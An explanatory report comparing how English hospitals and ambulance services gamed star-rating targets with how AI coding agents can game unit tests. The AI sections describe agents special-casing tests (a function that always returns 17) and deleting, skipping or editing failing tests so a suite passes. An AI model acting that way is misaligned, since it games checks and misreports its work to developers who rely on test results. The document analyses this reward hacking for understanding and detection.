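# Gaming of hospital and police targets compared with coding agents that special-case tests

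## Targets, tests and what counts as gaming them

In the early 2000s, an English hospital trust had to find a bed for every emergency patient within 12 hours of admission. Staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) records this case among several others. An AI coding agent (a language model that reads, edits and runs software with little supervision) can do much the same with a program. Suppose the agent is asked to write a function that adds up the prime numbers below any given number, and the only test checks the result for 10. A function that always returns 17 will pass.

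In each case, somebody wanted a result that was hard to measure directly, so they chose a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place. They then set a target level for the proxy and attached a reward to meeting it or a penalty to missing it. Gaming means meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking when an AI system does this to get a high score. The trolleys are an example of relabelling, which means moving a case into another category without changing the case itself. The function that always returns 17 is an example of special-casing, which means writing code that gives the right answer for the tested inputs without solving the general problem.

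### Government by targets and the star ratings

Gwyn Bevan, a management scientist at the London School of Economics, and Christopher Hood, a scholar of government at Oxford, describe government by targets as a control loop, like a thermostat. Officials set a measurable target in advance, a monitoring system compares performance with it, and rewards or sanctions follow. The Soviet Union ran its state enterprises this way for about sixty years. Western advocates of "results-driven government" took up the approach from the 1980s, as the Soviet version was collapsing. Many public managers also liked it, because the usual alternative was a set of conflicting and half-stated objectives under which they failed whatever they did.

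Targets work only if the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between measures that are dials and measures that are tin openers. A waiting time is close to a dial, because it is more or less what one wants to know. A hospital's death rate is a tin opener. A high rate is a reason to investigate, since the surgeons may be poor or the patients may have been sicker to begin with. There are no usable data on much of the clinical quality of health care.

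England's star ratings attached heavy consequences to this kind of measurement. From 2001 the Department of Health, and later an independent inspectorate, published a score of zero to three stars for each trust (the local organisation that runs a hospital, an ambulance service or other care). The ratings began with acute hospitals, added ambulance trusts in 2002, and covered every type of trust from 2003 until the final set in July 2005 (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). A few key targets, mostly about waiting, counted most, followed by a longer "balanced scorecard" of other indicators. The first round used 21 measures, nine of them for key targets, according to Community Care's *Social services*. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations.

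Trusts with three stars received public praise and "earned autonomy", meaning less supervision from the centre. A trust with no stars was publicly labelled a failure, and its chief executive risked losing the job. Twelve trusts got no stars in September 2001, and the press called them the "dirty dozen". Public Finance's *No-star trusts need more time* (2001) reported that ministers threatened to sack the twelve chief executives unless things improved, with three months to respond for the six who had been in post for at least 18 months and a year for the six newer ones. *UK Government action to improve performance in English NHS hospitals* described how rival teams could bid to take over the management if nothing changed.

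The threat was real, but the government did not carry it out in every case. Five months later, the health minister John Hutton said in a parliamentary answer that eight of the twelve chief executives were still in post, though his list has only seven names, one of them an interim (Hansard, 2002). Another chief executive, who had left the day before his trust received its zero, denied that the rating was the reason and told HSJ (2002), the health managers' trade journal, that the way the government announced the results had caused "untold distress" to staff and patients.

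Bevan and Hamblin argue that performance measures are effective when they can damage reputations. Part of their evidence is a controlled experiment in Wisconsin, where Judith Hibbard's team used a report that ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. The team compared hospitals whose results were published through a website, newspaper inserts and libraries with hospitals where only the managers received a report and hospitals that received none. The publicly reported hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Their managers expected no effect on market share, and later figures showed none, but managers at the poorly scoring hospitals acted because the report might damage their hospital's reputation. Hibbard hypothesised that a measurement system has an effect if it ranks providers, reaches a wide public, is easy to understand and is repeated.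 England's star ratings met all these conditions, but they also put jobs at stake, so the English experience alone cannot show how much of the response came from shame and how much from fear of dismissal.

Reported performance against the key targets improved a great deal. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood (2006) write that nobody would want to go back to the earlier waits for patients. They leave open how far gaming undermined the gains, because no one audited the figures systematically. The star ratings ended after 2005, but the naming of the best and worst hospital trusts has since returned under Wes Streeting. Kennedy objects to this in *Dear Wes Streeting, naming and shaming hospitals fixes nothing*.

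### Unit tests as a target for coding agents

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expected. The test passes if the two match. In the example above, the test calls the function with the number 10 and checks for 17, the sum of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Programmers write tests from a specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, and collect them in a test suite. A suite nearly always covers only a sample of the possible inputs, since nobody can try them all.

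A coding agent reads the request and the relevant files, changes some code, and runs the tests. If any fail, it reads the error messages, which often point to a real fault, and changes the code again. Tests that the agent can read or run while it works are called visible tests. Developers can also keep some tests back to run afterwards, and these are called held-out (or hidden) tests. The agent usually takes a passing visible suite as the sign that the job is done, much as a human programmer does.

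Tests are also used earlier, in training. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the model attempts a problem many times, and a computer scores each attempt by running the tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains that this is attractive because correct behaviour over a long software task is hard to define step by step, whereas a passing test suite at the end can be checked.

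*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes two ways to calculate a reward from a program's test results. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test for a problem and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests the program passes. A program that passes nine tests out of ten therefore earns 0 under the binary reward and 0.9 under the pass-rate reward. Training aims to maximize the expected reward of the model's programs across all problems.

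Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the binary reward a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. They point out that a high score under the pass-rate reward can mean very little, because one hard test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same piece of functionality, and many of the trivial ones may already have passed before the agent changed any code. Their method gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass, and they report better results on software benchmarks than with either the binary or the pass-rate reward.

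Whichever formula the developers choose, the reward depends only on the s_k. With one test on the number 10, a function that always returns 17 and a function that really adds up primes both have s_1 = 1, so both earn the full reward. *SWE-RM* (2025) similarly argues that feedback from tests cannot distinguish between two attempts that both pass. Its concern is a coarse training signal rather than gaming, but special-casing goes undetected for the same reason.

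Tests can miss a lot. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the objectives that a reward has to combine into a single number, but ordinary unit tests mostly check correctness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes that, even for correctness, test-based rewards train models effectively when the suites are good but are limited when coverage is incomplete. The expected answers can also be wrong. *CodeMidas* (2026), a project that builds training problems from existing code, reviews solutions to see whether the tests judged them correctly and runs adversarial attempts to find out whether the answers have leaked.

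Training a coding agent against tests has all the parts of Bevan and Hood's control loop: a measurable result specified in advance, a check against it, and a consequence. The consequence, however, is a change in what the model tends to do rather than dismissal or embarrassment.

### Ratchets, thresholds and output distortion

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the mid-1970s about measures of the money supply, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Gaming is a large part of the reason, but writers disagree about what counts as gaming. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska note that the word has no single accepted definition and that people usually distinguish it from outright lying. They cite a Soviet magazine cartoon in which a factory with an annual target for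 nails, set in tons, produces one gigantic nail. The factory really made the nail and broke no rule. Bevan and Hood also include fabricated data among the possible explanations for a reported success. A wider definition that covers fabrication is more useful for a comparison with software, since a false record defeats the purpose of a target at least as thoroughly as a giant nail.

The definition of gaming has to include purpose, because the method alone is rarely enough to identify it. Like code that special-cases tests, a function that looks up the number of days in a month from a table returns stored answers, but it is good code because the table covers every case in the specification.

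Bevan and Hood take three effects of targets from the literature on Soviet planning. One is the ratchet effect, which arises when controllers base each year's target on the previous year's performance. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason not to beat the target by much, even if they easily could, because the next one would be harder. Bevan and Hood repeat a saying that the wise Soviet director fulfilled 105 per cent of the plan but never 125 per cent.

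A threshold effect occurs when a cut-off gives units below it a reason to improve but gives units well above it a reason to let performance slip, so results cluster near the target. A hospital with excellent results and a few failures can be rated below a mediocre one whose cases all fall just within the limit. Setting a single target for the whole system avoids penalising past success but tends to strengthen the threshold effect. Basing targets on each unit's own record tends to weaken it, but brings back the ratchet effect, in which past success makes future targets harder. A binary test reward creates only a threshold effect, because a program that barely passes every test receives the same reward as an excellent one.

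The literature uses "output distortion" in two senses. Bevan and Hood define it as achieving targets by sacrificing significant but unmeasured aspects of performance, as when Soviet factories met their quantity targets but let quality fall. Hood's "Gaming in Targetworld" (2006) also includes manipulation of the reported results. Bevan and Hood use the term more loosely when they discuss the evidence, including altered ambulance times and trolleys counted as beds alongside real neglect. This report uses "output distortion by neglect" when unmeasured work suffers and "output distortion by manipulation" when the reported figure is false or misleading.

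Coding agents can distort output by neglect or by manipulation. An agent that gets a feature working but leaves a security hole that no test covers has done so by neglect. Manipulation includes editing, skipping or loosening tests so that faulty code passes. Special-casing involves some of both, because it neglects every untested input and also makes a true test result misleading.

### Four things a met target can mean

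Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation reports meeting its targets, the centre cannot tell which of four situations it is looking at unless it knows which organisations are candid and which are inclined to game. Each situation has a counterpart in a passing test suite.

1. All is well. The organisation performs as its controllers would wish, in the work they measure and in the work they do not. For a program, this means that the code does what the specification asks on every input, and is also secure, fast and readable enough for its users.

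2. Unmeasured work has suffered. The targeted service really is better, at the expense of something that no target covers. The prime-summing function may be correct for every number while the agent, in the course of writing it, broke another feature that had no test.

3. The target was hit and the point missed. The measured figure is fine, but what people did to produce it is at odds with the goal behind it. The function that always returns 17 belongs here. Nobody touched the test, the pass is a real pass, and the function is useless.

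4. Failure was concealed. The organisation missed the target and hid the fact, by exploiting an ambiguous definition or by making up the data. In software this is the weakened test: the agent deletes the one that fails, marks it to be skipped, or changes the expected answer to whatever the faulty code returns. The suite passes, and the original suite would not have.

The line between hitting the target while missing the point and concealing a failure is blurry. Counting a trolley in a hallway as a bed misses the point if the official definition of a bed is loose enough to include it, and conceals a failure if it is not. The classification can therefore depend on the wording of a rule that few people outside the service have read. The line is usually clearer in software, because the developer can compare the test files before and after the agent's work to see whether they changed.

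An honest mistake is not gaming, but it can look the same from outside. Suppose that an agent honestly tries to write the prime-summing function and counts as prime 2, 3 and every larger number that neither of them divides. Below 10 that gives 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the function passes the visible test, as does the one that always returns 17. But it wrongly counts 25 as prime, and a held-out test on the number 100 would fail both functions. Only someone who reads the code can see that one function is a mistaken attempt at the problem and the other doesn't attempt it. The equivalent for a hospital is inspecting the records and the wards, which is partly why Bevan and Hood wanted the figures properly audited.

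## Emergency department waits: trolleys counted as beds

Patients admitted through an English emergency department (accident and emergency, or A&E) wait first for a doctor and then, after the decision to admit them, for space on a ward. They often spend the second wait on a trolley, a wheeled stretcher. In the early 2000s the government set one target for the wait on a trolley and another for the whole stay in the department. Hospitals found ways to meet both targets without getting patients to a ward any sooner. They also made real cuts in waiting, and the official figures include both the real cuts and the apparent ones.

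### What started and stopped each clock

In Bevan and Hood's account, the 12 hours in the trolley-wait target began at emergency admission. This must mean the decision to admit, since the patient doesn't yet have a bed at that point, so hours spent waiting for a doctor before the decision didn't count. The clock stopped when the patient got a bed, so the recorded wait depended on what the hospital called a bed. Ministers presumably wanted patients on a ward, with nurses, equipment and some privacy, and the bed was a proxy for these.

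The government's NHS Plan promised that by 2004 nobody would wait in A&E for more than four hours between arrival and "admission, transfer or discharge" (Locker and Mason, 2005, *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*). The government later allowed for some clinical exceptions, and from January 2005 it required 98 per cent of patients to spend less than four hours in the department.

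The four-hour clock stops when a patient is discharged, admitted or transferred, but patients who are admitted or transferred may still need care. Someone who goes home after three hours with a broken wrist in plaster meets the target, and so does someone who moves to another unit after three hours and fifty minutes, still waiting for a diagnosis. A hospital with no free ward beds could stop the trolley clock by putting the patient on something that counted as a bed, and the four-hour clock by moving the patient to another unit.

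### The evidence for the trolley story

The best evidence comes from Surrey and Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust, which the Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate for the National Health Service (NHS), reviewed in 2002. Bevan and Hood took the case of the hallway trolleys from a numbered paragraph of the commission's report. Their one-sentence account omits how many trolleys there were, how long patients stayed and who made the decision. Still, the case is an official inspectorate's finding about a named trust, which most stories of this kind lack.

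The same inspectorate criticised East Kent Hospitals NHS Trust in March 2002. Letters had been tacked to the walls along the trust's A&E corridors, as if the spaces were bed bays. Laurance (2002), in *Damning report shows hospital trust's failures*, writes that this was done to disguise how long patients were staying on trolleys. Staff told the inspectors that patients routinely spent up to two days in the corridors, where it was hard to get to resuscitation equipment. In the passage Laurance quotes, the inspectors are more cautious about motive and criticise an "inaccurate representation of the waiting time" for admission to the wards. The letters could also have been meant to help doctors at the trust, who Laurance says couldn't find their patients.

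The Independent's *Hospitals pretend trolleys are beds* reports a different tactic, moving real beds into emergency departments. Alan Milburn, the health secretary, had told hospitals to leave nobody untreated on a trolley for more than four hours. Community health councils, which monitored the NHS locally, said that hospitals were bringing in beds because the official statistics counted only patients waiting on trolleys. Malcolm Alexander, chief officer of the council in Southwark, which regularly surveyed waits across London and Surrey, said that people on beds were waiting 50 or 60 hours. An A&E sister who sat on the council of the Royal College of Nursing agreed that this happened. These witnesses were well placed to know, but the article names no hospital and cites no inspection, so it is weaker evidence than the Surrey and Sussex finding.

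In a more colourful version of the story, staff took the wheels off trolleys so they could call them beds. Neither Bevan and Hood nor The Independent's article mentions wheels, and without a named hospital or a witness, this version is only an anecdote.

Moving a real bed into A&E, unlike relabelling a trolley, can make a two-day wait more comfortable, and Alexander allowed that the practice might benefit some patients. It still defeated the purpose of the target if the target was meant to get people to a ward.

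### The measured week, the four-hour peak and the ambulance queue

In March 2003 the government measured A&E waits as a milestone towards the 2004 target, and hospitals knew the dates in advance. Bevan and Hood cite surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, which reported that it was common for hospitals to bring in extra staff for the measured period and to cancel operations, which frees beds for emergency patients.

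Opposition MPs put the BMA's findings to a health minister, David Lammy, that June. In the exchange in Hansard (2003), Andrew George said departments had performed much worse before and after the measured period. Evan Harris said many doctors had reported longer waits for the most seriously ill patients, and there were concerns about hospitals rushing patients through, admitting them inappropriately or sending them to the wrong department.

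Lammy replied that the BMA had surveyed only 30 per cent of its members and had not covered every trust. He also said that performance had improved every month since September, including in April, after the measurement period ended. The survey can't establish how many hospitals did these things, although it is reasonable evidence that some did. The April improvement is Lammy's best argument, because performance should have been worse in April than at the end of March if hospitals had made only a short burst of effort. But he gave no figure for the improvement, and trusts measured and reported their own waits.

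Extra staff gave a better service to the people who came in that week, because a department with more doctors sees patients faster. Adding them was still gaming, because the results from a short period were used to represent the whole year. Lammy quoted the chairman of the BMA's A&E committee, who said that many of the doctors were proud of the service they had given during the week of monitoring, and that it depended on keeping staffing levels up. If hospitals had kept the extra staff, they would have been doing exactly what the government wanted.

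Locker and Mason studied the time that individual patients spent in major English emergency departments, meaning those with 24-hour cover and most core services. Bevan and Hood report that the distribution peaked at the four-hour target, although much less dramatically than the spike in ambulance response times at eight minutes. Without a deadline, one would expect the number of departures to tail off fairly smoothly. A peak shows that the deadline affected either what staff did or what they wrote down, but it could have come about in several ways:

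- Staff speeded up care for patients who would otherwise have waited five or six hours. This is a real improvement.
- Staff moved patients to another unit, or sent them home, before they were ready.
- Patients who could have left after three hours stayed longer because staff were busy with those closer to the limit. This is the threshold effect.
- Staff recorded a departure at 3 hours 58 minutes when the patient left at 4 hours 10.

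The distribution alone can't show how much each of these contributed. To find out, someone would have to follow the patients who left just before the deadline and check where they went, what treatment they had received and whether they soon came back.

Hospitals could also delay the start of the four-hour clock. Bevan and Hood, citing the Commission for Health Improvement, describe hospitals making patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. An ambulance in a queue can't answer another call, so this form of output distortion also neglected people who hadn't yet reached a hospital. Bevan and Hood say it may have delayed help for seriously ill people, and they point to a newspaper report of a death.

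### What patients reported, and how far waits really fell

Patients reported longer waits than hospitals did. Bevan and Hood compare official figures for 2004/05, in which 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E, with a survey in which only 77 per cent of patients said they had.

Gaming may account for some of this 19-point gap, but there are duller explanations:

- A patient who moves from A&E to an assessment unit may think of it all as one wait, whereas the hospital's clock stops at the move.
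- People misremember how long they waited, especially when they were in pain.
- The patients who answer a survey may differ from those who don't.
- Hospital records were poor. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found weaknesses in how departments recorded time. Most of their information systems were older than the targets, and some were more than ten years old.

In 2002/03, 139 of 158 acute trusts officially saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in the survey reported being seen in that time. Over the next two years the survey figure rose to 77 per cent. This rise is more informative than the gap in 2002/03, because patients had no target to meet and an improvement that existed only on paper should not have shown up in their answers.

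The gap also stayed at roughly 20 points while the pressure on hospitals grew. That looks more like a constant difference in how patients and hospitals measure time than like steadily increasing manipulation. But this is weak evidence, because the official figure for 2002/03 covers most trusts and is not a national average, and a constant amount of gaming would also produce a constant gap.

Other evidence points to a real improvement. The National Audit Office found that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. Every trust had reduced the time patients spent there, even though more people were using the service. The auditors also found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

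*Emergency department crowding*, a systematic review, summarises a 2011 analysis by Mason of 735,588 visits over four years to 15 English hospitals, chosen to include high, middle and low performers. The proportion of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9 to 96.3 per cent, and the median stay of patients who went on to be inpatients fell by 25 minutes. The fall in the median matters because these patients need a bed, so hospitals have the most reason to move them around. But the target applied across England, so this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the extra money and staff of the same years. Shorter stays in A&E also don't show that patients went somewhere suitable afterwards.

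Shorter waits would be worth having even if some of the reported reduction was false. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* cites research that links long waits with longer inpatient stays, higher mortality and higher costs. It also reports that the government lowered the required level from 98 to 95 per cent in 2010, and that hospitals in England as a whole had not met even this since July 2015. Between 2011/12 and 2015/16, an average of 1.1 million waits a year exceeded four hours, about 400,000 more than the target allowed.

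This long failure suggests that gaming had limits. If hospitals could have met the target just by moving and reclassifying patients, they could have kept doing so after 2015. The comparison is imperfect because the star ratings had ended by then, and chief executives may have had less to fear from missing the target.

### Assessment units and same-day emergency care

Moving a patient out of A&E before the four hours are up may be gaming or good medicine, depending on the care the patient gets next. In the 2003 debate, George complained that patients moved to other parts of the hospital were no better off, because they were still on trolleys but no longer counted towards the four-hour target. Lammy answered that the Royal Cornwall Hospital, in George's area, was exceeding its target because of a new medical assessment unit, and that the trust had also put £2 million into a new ward. The four-hour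 figure would improve whether the unit had its own doctors and could start tests at once, which would help patients, or was just another holding area, which would not.

The government is now expanding same-day emergency care units, a more developed version of the same idea. They assess and treat people who need hospital attention but can probably go home by the evening. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £450 million to expand same-day and urgent care services and improve the flow of patients through hospitals, according to Westminster Brief's *NHS* (2026). These units can spare patients an unnecessary night in hospital and free A&E staff for sicker people.

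They also make the four-hour figure harder to interpret. If the clock stops when a patient enters the unit, a hospital can raise its score by sending people there earlier, even if a doctor sees them no sooner. If the hospital leaves these patients out of its A&E count, the score may fall, because they are often the ones who would have gone home quickly. The time from first arrival to the start of treatment, wherever that happens, would better show whether patients have gained.

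Ministers still use the four-hour standard. The health minister Karin Smyth told the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee (2026) on 11 March 2026 that it was an important indicator for public confidence. She said she supported targets but admitted that they sometimes drive behaviour. Sarah-Jane Marsh, who directs urgent and emergency care at NHS England, the service's national management body, said that getting back to the four-hour standard was the key commitment.

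### The 45-minute definition of corridor care

The March 2026 hearing was mainly about corridor care, the treatment of patients in corridors and other places not meant for treatment. The government has promised to end corridor care by 2029. Until recently, hospitals had no common way to count it. Nicola Ranger, who leads the Royal College of Nursing, told the committee that she had met a patient who had sat in a chair for 72 hours without anyone recording it.

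NHS England's *Additional actions to virtually eliminate corridor care*, a letter that Marsh sent to hospital leaders that month, defined corridor care as a patient spending at least 45 minutes in a clinically inappropriate area of an emergency department or a general ward. The threshold matches an existing 45-minute protocol for ambulance handovers, and NHS England hopes to cut both to 30 minutes in 2027/28.

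NHS England's *Corridor care definition* gives hospitals five questions to ask about a space. They cover safety and equipment such as oxygen and call bells, privacy, dignity (including access to food, water and toilets), whether patients can sleep, and whether the infection control team has approved the space. If the answer to any of them is no, care given there counts as corridor care. This is a much better test than asking whether a patient is on a trolley or a bed, because it covers the conditions a bed was supposed to indicate, and a trust could not pass it just by putting letters on a corridor wall.

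The counting rules leave more room for gaming. Emergency departments count every case from midnight to midnight, but wards report only the patients in corridor spaces at 8 a.m. A ward that keeps six people in its corridor all night and finds places for them at 7.45 can report none.

NHS England's *Corridor care*, a set of worked examples, also excludes patients temporarily "bedded" in clinical areas such as theatre recovery, even though a recovery room might well fail the question about sleep. Patients who arrive by ambulance don't count until the crew has handed them over and left the department. Someone who waits in a corridor for more than 45 minutes for an X-ray counts if the wait is unsafe or lacks privacy and dignity, but someone waiting for admission counts even if they have privacy. Two hospitals could easily record similar patients differently even if both were honest.

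The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *NHS England corridor care definition interesting but meaningful change must follow* (2026) objected that the definition would leave out some patients who wait for admission in rapid-assessment spaces or in areas not officially part of the emergency department. Patients on waiting-room chairs might not count either. The college found the 45-minute threshold hard to justify and expected hospitals to manipulate the figures, as it had seen them do before. Its president, Ian Higginson, told the committee that patients can be hidden in all sorts of places that are not corridors.

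Joe Robertson, a Conservative member of the committee, asked whether hospitals would simply leave patients in ambulances. Ranger replied that hospitals couldn't game the measure that way, because separate ambulance handover figures would show the delay. Robertson pointed out that the corridor figure would still improve. Ranger then gave an example of the reverse, in which a hospital told her that its 45-minute ambulance handovers were going brilliantly but didn't mention the five extra patients stuck on a ward to make this possible.

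NHS England had anticipated the problem with ambulances, and Marsh's letter tells hospitals to monitor handover delays alongside corridor care so that reducing one doesn't worsen the other. This should show when patients are simply moved between the corridor and the ambulance queue, but it is less useful when they go somewhere neither measure covers, such as a theatre recovery room. Higginson preferred the existing four-hour and 12-hour figures, reasoning that a department that got all its patients through in four hours would rarely have anyone in a corridor. He also blamed overcrowding mainly on a lack of available beds, which a new definition doesn't fix.

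Some hospitals do seem to have cleared their corridors. Tim Briggs, who leads an NHS improvement programme that has worked with 30 of the worst-affected trusts, told the committee that the trust running Queen's Hospital in Romford now had no corridor care. He said it had used 10,444 fewer hours of temporary nursing in corridors in February 2026 than in February 2025. In Hull, delayed ambulance handovers fell by 27 per cent in the first six weeks of new clinical standards, and the number of patients waiting more than 12 hours in the emergency department fell by 47 per cent.

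Briggs was describing the results of his own programme and chose the examples. The Hull results are still encouraging because the ambulance queue and long waits inside the emergency department both fell. If the hospital had shortened the queue just by filling the department, those waits would have tended to rise. The saving in nursing hours at Romford is also useful evidence because it doesn't depend on where the hospital says its patients were.

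Smyth (2026) told the committee in a May letter that the government had set no interim national targets for corridor care and wanted to establish a clear baseline first. Hospitals therefore have some reason to report high numbers at the start, since a high baseline makes later progress look better, but high numbers could also hurt their reputations once the figures are public.

When the first corridor care data came out, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine thought the numbers looked low in some areas. In a statement carried in Hippocratic Post's *RCEM response to corridor care data*, the College doubted the accuracy of the figures and called the definition open to gaming. A low count could equally come from staff who were too busy to fill in a new form, or who read the five questions differently from staff elsewhere. Visiting the hospital at night would help to determine the cause.

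## Ambulance times and waiting lists: altered records and neglected patients

An ambulance's response time needs only two clock readings, so it should be harder to manipulate than a measure that depends on whether a trolley counts as a bed. Yet in the early 2000s, staff at about a third of England's ambulance trusts changed the times. In the same years, Bristol Eye Hospital met a waiting-time target, and its clinical director said it did so by delaying other patients, some of whom lost their sight. No falsification has been reported there, so even a perfect audit of the records, which would have detected the changed ambulance times, would have found nothing wrong at the eye hospital.

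### When the clock started and which calls counted

In 1996 the government set ambulance services a target of reaching 75 per cent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. This became a key target in the star ratings in 2002. Officials cited clinical evidence that meeting it could save the lives of up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year.

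The eight-minute target had a reasonable basis. Bevan and Hamblin cite an analysis of Scottish cardiac arrest patients whom crews had reached within 14 minutes. Only 6 per cent survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that 8 per cent would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10 per cent if they had arrived within five. These estimates suggest that every minute saved improves survival, with no threshold at eight minutes.

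Officially, the clock started once the call-taker had established the details of the emergency and stopped when a response vehicle or an approved first responder reached the scene. The time spent on questions at the start of the call didn't count, and trusts differed in when they considered the questions finished. A national review in 2005 moved the start to the moment the call reached the control room.

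Trusts also decided which calls belonged in category A. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls in this category ranged from under 10 per cent at some trusts to over 50 per cent at others. Local populations can't differ that much in how often their lives are in danger, so the trusts must have been applying different standards. A high or low share doesn't prove gaming, however. A cautious service might put every doubtful call in the top category, which would make the target harder to meet because it would have to rush to half its calls.

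It becomes gaming when the expected arrival time affects the category. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put an incident in category A if a crew could get there in eight minutes and in a lower category if not, or changed the category after the job was over. Relabelling incidents this way would raise the score without getting ambulances there any faster. The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate that had reported on the hallway trolleys, found hard evidence of it only once.

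### The spike at eight minutes

Response times depend on distance, traffic and where the nearest crew is, so the number of calls at each response time should fall gradually around eight minutes, with small random ups and downs but no sudden break. Bevan and Hood call this a "noisy decline". The inspectors had found one service where staff had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then checked data from every English ambulance service and found signs of the same practice in around a third of trusts. Some graphs had a slight step at eight minutes and some had a bulge. The most dramatic had a tall spike at eight minutes and fewer calls than expected just after it.

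The inspectors also tested whether the breaks could be due to chance. They fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time between 7 minutes 1 second and 8 minutes, and used it to predict how many calls should fall in the following minute. In most of the trusts where they judged the break significant, the actual number lay outside the 95 per cent prediction interval, the range that should contain 95 per cent of results if the trend continued. This method probably overestimates how many calls are missing, because any times that staff moved into the earlier minute also raise the prediction, but it is still a good way to detect that staff moved times.

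A peak just before a deadline can come from real effort, as some of the peak at four hours in emergency departments probably did. But a ward sister who wants a patient out by 3 hours 55 minutes has much more control over the timing than an ambulance driver in traffic, so real effort is a less plausible explanation for the spike in ambulance times.

One trust's recorded response times had spikes at every whole minute. Its recording systems were so poor that staff entered many times by hand, to the nearest minute. The spikes at other minutes, where the trust had nothing to gain, were as tall as the one at eight minutes, which suggests that the eight-minute spike came from rounding, although on its own it would have looked like gaming.

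The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to recorded times improved a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, while performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Altered times therefore do not account for most of the improvement. The estimate does not cover starting the clock late or putting calls in convenient categories, which leave no spike in the recorded times. Bevan and Hamblin consider these practices more troubling than the altered times.

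Staff kept altering times after the inspectors had exposed the practice. In Wiltshire, which the inspectors had named among the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. After whistle-blowers at one trust complained, a wider audit in 2006 found inaccurate response times at six of 31 trusts. Some had recategorised calls afterwards to fit the time achieved. Others had failed to synchronise the control room's clocks with the paramedics', which could easily have been an oversight.

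### Slower calls and faster services

An ambulance service that recorded its response times accurately could still have neglected patients. Doctors' urgent requests for an ambulance weren't in category A, so control rooms could give them lower priority. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls in eight minutes. Many ambulance staff felt that a crew who arrived in 8.01 minutes and saved the patient had failed.

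The figures for less urgent calls suggest that the improvement followed the targets. The number of trusts that reached 75 per cent of category A calls within eight minutes rose from three in 2000/01 to 26 in 2004/05. For category B and C calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one trust managed this in any year. This isn't strong evidence of neglect, because crews ought to go to life-threatening calls first. Stronger evidence is that performance on category B and C calls got worse when the government dropped a slower target for them for the first half of 2004/05.

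The comparison with the rest of the UK suggests that response times in England did improve. Wales had the same 75 per cent target but no star ratings. When its service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Scotland also reached less than 60 per cent of these calls in eight minutes. Staff in Wales and Scotland had less reason to alter their times, so English gaming may explain part of the gap, but a 6 per cent correction at the worst trusts is too small to account for most of it. Some English services also made changes that could explain their improvement. Essex bought new vehicles and changed its staffing. London, which had reached only about 40 per cent of category A calls in time, reached 75.1 per cent after carrying out a service improvement plan.

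### The nine trusts that adjusted their waiting lists

The government wanted nobody to wait more than 18 months for a planned operation. In December 2001 the National Audit Office, which had named six trusts that July, reported that nine had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists. The adjustments affected nearly 6,000 patient records, and three of the trusts had been making them for about three years or more. The auditors called this "a major breach of public trust" (Accountancy Age, *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'*, 2001).

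BBC News' *How the figures were fiddled* (2001) describes how hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. The most common method was to suspend patients from the list. Hospitals may do this when someone is too ill for surgery or is going on holiday, but these hospitals did it without a valid reason. Surrey and Sussex Healthcare, the trust with the hallway trolleys, asked patients by letter when they were going on holiday. Staff then offered them surgery in those weeks and suspended them when they turned it down. The records were true, since the hospital had made each offer and the patient had refused it. Plymouth moved patients to a separate "planned" list. South Warwickshire added only urgent cases to its list, which made other patients' waits look shorter.

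At Barts and the London, a trust that runs two large teaching hospitals, auditors concluded that the admissions manager had altered records "deliberately and systematically". She changed the recorded dates of doctors' decisions to admit patients, and entered admission dates for patients who were still waiting, so that they seemed to have had their operations. The trust's board didn't know about the long waits, which came to light when a health authority asked why a patient classed as urgent had been waiting nearly 20 months. False records like these can cause neglect as well as hide it, because a hospital has no reason to call in a patient it believes it has already treated.

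The total of nearly 6,000 records covers very different kinds of conduct. South Warwickshire accounted for an estimated 2,000 patients and University College London for five. According to Bevan and Hood, the causes ranged from junior staff following established but incorrect procedures to what appeared to be deliberate manipulation. A clerk who suspends patients as a supervisor taught her is making an honest mistake, although whoever devised the procedure may have been dishonest. BBC News reported that Barts and the London described its case as an organisational and systemic failure for which no one individual was to blame. That is hard to reconcile with the auditors' account of the manager, but the trust also failed by having a system in which one person could hide long waits from the board.

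In four of the nine cases the trust found the problem itself, and the other five came out only after outsiders applied pressure. The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* recommended a closer look at trusts that had suspended more than 10 per cent of their patients and had more than 2 per cent waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both conditions. High suspension rates aren't wrong in themselves, but a hospital with very long waits has a motive to suspend patients improperly.

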